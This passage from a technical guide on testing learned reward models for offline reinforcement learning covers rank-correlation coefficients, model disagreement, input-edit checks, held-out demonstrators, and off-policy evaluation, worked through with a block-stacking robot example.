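In one example, a car that drives safely earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten therefore earns 4 on average, more than the parked car, but a person would probably rather leave the car parked. The reward's ranking of these four options agrees with the person's likely ranking on five of the six pairs, which gives a rank correlation of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

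Without ties, the coefficient is twice the ranking accuracy minus one, so the block-stacking model scores 0.77 on all its pairs and 0.10 on the near misses. Ties lower the score less than mistakes do. A reward that orders five of ten pairs correctly and ties the other five scores 0.71. If it ordered those five incorrectly instead, it would score 0.

Potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the episodes in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. The proof also assumes infinitely long episodes. In a short clip, shaping adds a term for the last state as well as the first, so two equivalent rewards can produce different rankings of the same clips.

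The coefficient can't detect disagreement about behaviour missing from the ranked episodes, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing episodes that differ in kind. In a small grid world where an agent looks for food and water, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used the coefficient to predict which of two rewards would train the preferred driver, and its predictions were comfortably better than chance only with about 100 preferences. Ranking 12 episodes settles 66 pairs, so the two studies' data requirements are closer than 12 and 100 suggest. The grid world's rankings also came from an exact score, while the racing preferences came from a vision-language model that matched people's choices 74 per cent of the time.

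Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps people find good rewards. In the grid world, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards. They picked the one that trained better policies 93 per cent of the time when they saw the coefficient and 65 per cent when they saw only the reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad 63 per cent of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20 per cent for the five who didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both studies trained their policies online, where nothing keeps a policy close to recorded behaviour.

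### Disagreement between reward models

Many reward functions are consistent with the same demonstrations, and training several models shows some of that range. The tester might train five reward models from different random starting weights, or on different parts of the data, and compare how they rank the same pairs of episodes. Rankings are safer to compare than raw rewards, which can differ in scale and shaping even when the models agree on which behavior is better.

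Suppose all five models agree on 96 of the 100 easy pairs but on only 4 of the 20 near misses. Five models guessing independently would all agree on about one pair in 16, so these models have learned little from the data about the near misses. Measuring agreement requires no human labels and can be done for every recording. The pairs on which the models disagree are good candidates for human labeling.

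Agreement among the five reward models is much weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that some are wrong. If every demonstration comes from one brightly lit workshop, all five may learn to reward bright light. Networks of the same design may also assign the same wrong reward to an unfamiliar state, such as giving a crushed block the reward of an intact one. Training each model on data from different demonstrators exposes some of these shared errors, but changing only the random seed would not.

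The case for this test is mainly theoretical. Five models are a rough sample of the set of plausible rewards that Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic method uses, so there is reason to distrust rewards on which the models disagree. This doesn't establish that low disagreement predicts a good policy.

### Which inputs drive the reward?

A tester can also edit a recording and check how the learned reward changes. Darkening the background should not affect the reward, but removing the top block from the stack should change it a lot. If darkening the background of one episode in each pair reverses 30 of 100 rankings, the model depends on lighting. In the CoinRun example from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, moving the coin in a recorded image would show whether the reward depends on the coin or the right-hand edge.

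A discriminator reward can be tested on the opening frames of recordings without editing them. As in TRAIL, a classifier that can tell demonstrations from other recordings by these frames alone is using an irrelevant cue. Another check is to train a second model on only the suspect input. If the frame number predicts the reward almost as well as the full video does, the reward model may be relying on the frame number.

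Plotting the reward can help in small tasks, but shaping can make a sensible reward look strange. A method by Jenner and Gleave, described in the survey by Yu and colleagues, first adds potential shaping to make the reward easier to read. Findings from the plot of the reshaped reward may also apply to the original.

Inspection finds only the cues that somebody thinks to check. An edited image may also be unlike anything in the training data, so an odd predicted reward could come from the editing itself. If an irrelevant change greatly alters the predicted reward, that is a reason to collect recordings in which the changed feature actually varies.

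### Holding out whole sources

The results of all the ranking tests depend on which recordings the tester sets aside. Many projects set aside a random tenth of the frames, which is close to testing on the training data. If frames were a twentieth of a second apart, 99 per cent of the test frames would have a training frame immediately before or after them. Setting aside whole episodes is better, but the test episodes still show the same operators at the same bench as the training episodes.

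Testing on a random split of the demonstrations estimates the reward model's average error on behaviour like that in the data. It cannot measure error on behaviour that the data never contain, even with more test episodes from the same source. For example, if no demonstrator rotates a block before placing it, the test episodes cannot show whether the model rewards that rotation correctly.

A tester can imitate the problem by leaving out a whole source:

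- **A demonstrator.** With ten operators, train ten reward models, each without one operator, and test each model on the missing person's episodes. A model that rewards personal habits will do worse on them.
- **A quality level.** Train on clean stacks and dropped blocks, then test on the wobbly stacks in between. T-REX made a harder version of this test when it learned from poor runs and predicted the returns of much better ones.
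- **A region.** Leave out every episode in which the block starts on the left of the table, or every recording from one workshop.

Suppose a reward model ranks 93 per cent of pairs correctly on a random split, but only 71 per cent when the test operators are left out of training. The second figure is the better guide to how well the model will score a policy that behaves differently from the operators in its training data. If ten operators are each left out in turn, the ten results should count as ten observations, even if they come from thousands of pairs, because all of one operator's episodes share the same habits. With only three operators, the average could be far from the model's accuracy on new operators.

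The same design can measure whether diversity helps. The tester holds out one operator's episodes and trains separate reward models on 900 episodes in total from one, three or nine of the other operators. If the models trained on more operators rank the held-out episodes more accurately, diversity has improved the reward model, since the amount of data is the same and no policy is involved. Repeating the test with each operator held out in turn reduces the chance that one unusual operator skews the result.

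Holding out a region of the data tests how the reward model extrapolates into that region, but it may extrapolate differently elsewhere. If no recording shows a crushed block, no way of splitting the data can test the reward the model assigns to one. The remaining options are to stage some failures safely or to keep the policy away from behaviour that nobody has recorded.

### Why off-policy evaluation can become circular

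Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates a policy's return from data that another policy produced. It needs rewards as an input, so it cannot replace a trial run when the true reward is unknown.

Importance sampling, the oldest approach, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would be likely to produce. Each step has a ratio, the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose the old policy chose evenly between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new one always takes the first. Only one recorded episode in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of 1,024. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of this estimate grows exponentially with episode length.

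Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these products. It starts with a rough estimate of Q and repeatedly fits a network to the target

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the new policy would take in the next state. The average of Q over starting states is the estimated return.

If the learned reward r̂ replaces r in this formula, FQE estimates J(π, r̂), the return under the learned reward, but the designer wants J(π, r). In the earlier example, the reward model overrates a crushed block, so even perfect OPE would rank the policy that holds on to a crushed block above the best policy.

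Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is an even worse way to compare reward models if each model scores its own policy, because doubling all of a model's rewards would double its score. Wulfe and colleagues add that even with the true rewards, OPE measures a reward model only through the policy learned from it, so the result mixes errors in the reward model with failures of policy learning.

A reward model can be tested against evidence from outside the model. Importance sampling, for example, can use one human label per episode, such as success or failure, instead of a reward for each step, though it still works less well on long episodes. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) proposes several ways to estimate how people would respond to a new policy from recorded feedback. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that existing off-policy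 evaluation methods estimate human feedback poorly because it is sparse and depends on many factors. Its method, which reconstructs a human reward for each step, was significantly more accurate. But the reconstructed reward is also learned, so it needs to be tested too, on feedback that neither model was trained on.

### Choosing among policies offline

Offline RL produces different policies with different settings. Once a designer has accepted a reward model, off-policy evaluation (OPE) can estimate which of these policies has the highest expected return under that model.

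Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) gave early grounds for optimism in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each of their simulated tasks, they trained 256 policies using behaviour cloning, critic-regularised regression or D4PG, which does nothing to keep its policy near the data. They then ran every policy to measure its actual return. However, the critics learned during training overestimated returns on every task. On the hardest tasks, which involve a simulated humanoid, the critics gave their highest estimates to D4PG's policies, which had the lowest actual returns.

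Re-evaluating the policies with fitted Q evaluation (FQE) reduced the overestimation. For behaviour cloning and critic-regularised regression, the rank correlation between estimated and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, it was quite low. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) therefore works best for policies that stay near the data, which are also the least likely to exploit a faulty reward. Paine and colleagues had true rewards in their logs, so their results don't reflect errors in a learned reward.

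They used default settings for FQE and left open how to choose them. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that relying on FQE replaces one selection problem with another that may be no easier. FQE's settings are hard to choose because an estimate of Q, unlike an ordinary regression, can't be scored by its prediction error on fresh data.

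Testing a value estimate by comparing each value with the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state can favor a wrong estimate when outcomes are random. For example, suppose that releasing a block leads with equal chance to a standing stack, worth 10, or a fallen one, worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of releasing it is 4.5. The correct estimate is off by 4.5 at every release, because the outcome is always better or worse than average, and it is exact afterwards. A wrong estimate that values the outcomes at 8 and 2 also values the release at 4.5, but it is off by only 2.7 at the release and by 2 afterwards. If half the records come from each step, the mean squared error is 10.1 for the correct estimate and 5.6 for the wrong one.

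*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) multiplies each miss by the difference between two candidate estimates, instead of squaring it, and averages the products so that chance misses cancel out. In the example, the correct estimate scores 0 and the wrong one scores 2. The full method subtracts a penalty for large differences, compares each candidate with all the others and selects the one whose worst score is lowest.

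On simulated robots, this method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, a similar method from 2025, on one benchmark and about equally accurate on another. Both methods take the recorded rewards as given, so they don't remove the circularity. With a learned reward, they select the best estimate of the learned return.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that need no new labels, since they can reject a reward model before anyone watches a video. Disagreement between models also shows which pairs are worth having a person label.

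| Order | Test | New human input | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening frames and edited inputs | None | TRAIL's experiments show that irrelevant cues can ruin a policy |
| 2 | Disagreement between models | None | Theoretical; shared errors go unnoticed |
| 3 | Successes against failures | One label per episode | In Konyushkova and colleagues' tests, very high scores led to good policies, but so did some low ones |
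| 4 | Near-miss rankings on held-out sources | About 100 comparisons or more | Two small user studies and the Gran Turismo test; Tien and colleagues' failures at 99 per cent show the limits |
| 5 | FQE, to choose among policies | None | Strong rankings in simulation with true rewards, for policies near the data |

Designers should set aside some comparisons for a single final check. If they test 20 reward models that rank pairs at random on 20 near-miss pairs, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one ranks 14 or more correctly. The practitioners who tuned the spacecraft's reward while they could see the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, so their final score on those pairs was no longer an independent test.

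A few supervised trials are more useful than further offline tests if they can be made safe. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) found limits to purely offline selection on standard robot benchmarks and proposed using a small amount of real interaction to help make the selection. In Paine and colleagues' experiments, the top five policies by estimated return usually included one close to the best in the whole set, provided the algorithm stayed near the data. People can judge five policies by watching them, without a reward function. Comparing these with a sixth policy, trained on the same recordings with every reward set to zero, would show whether the reward model had contributed anything.
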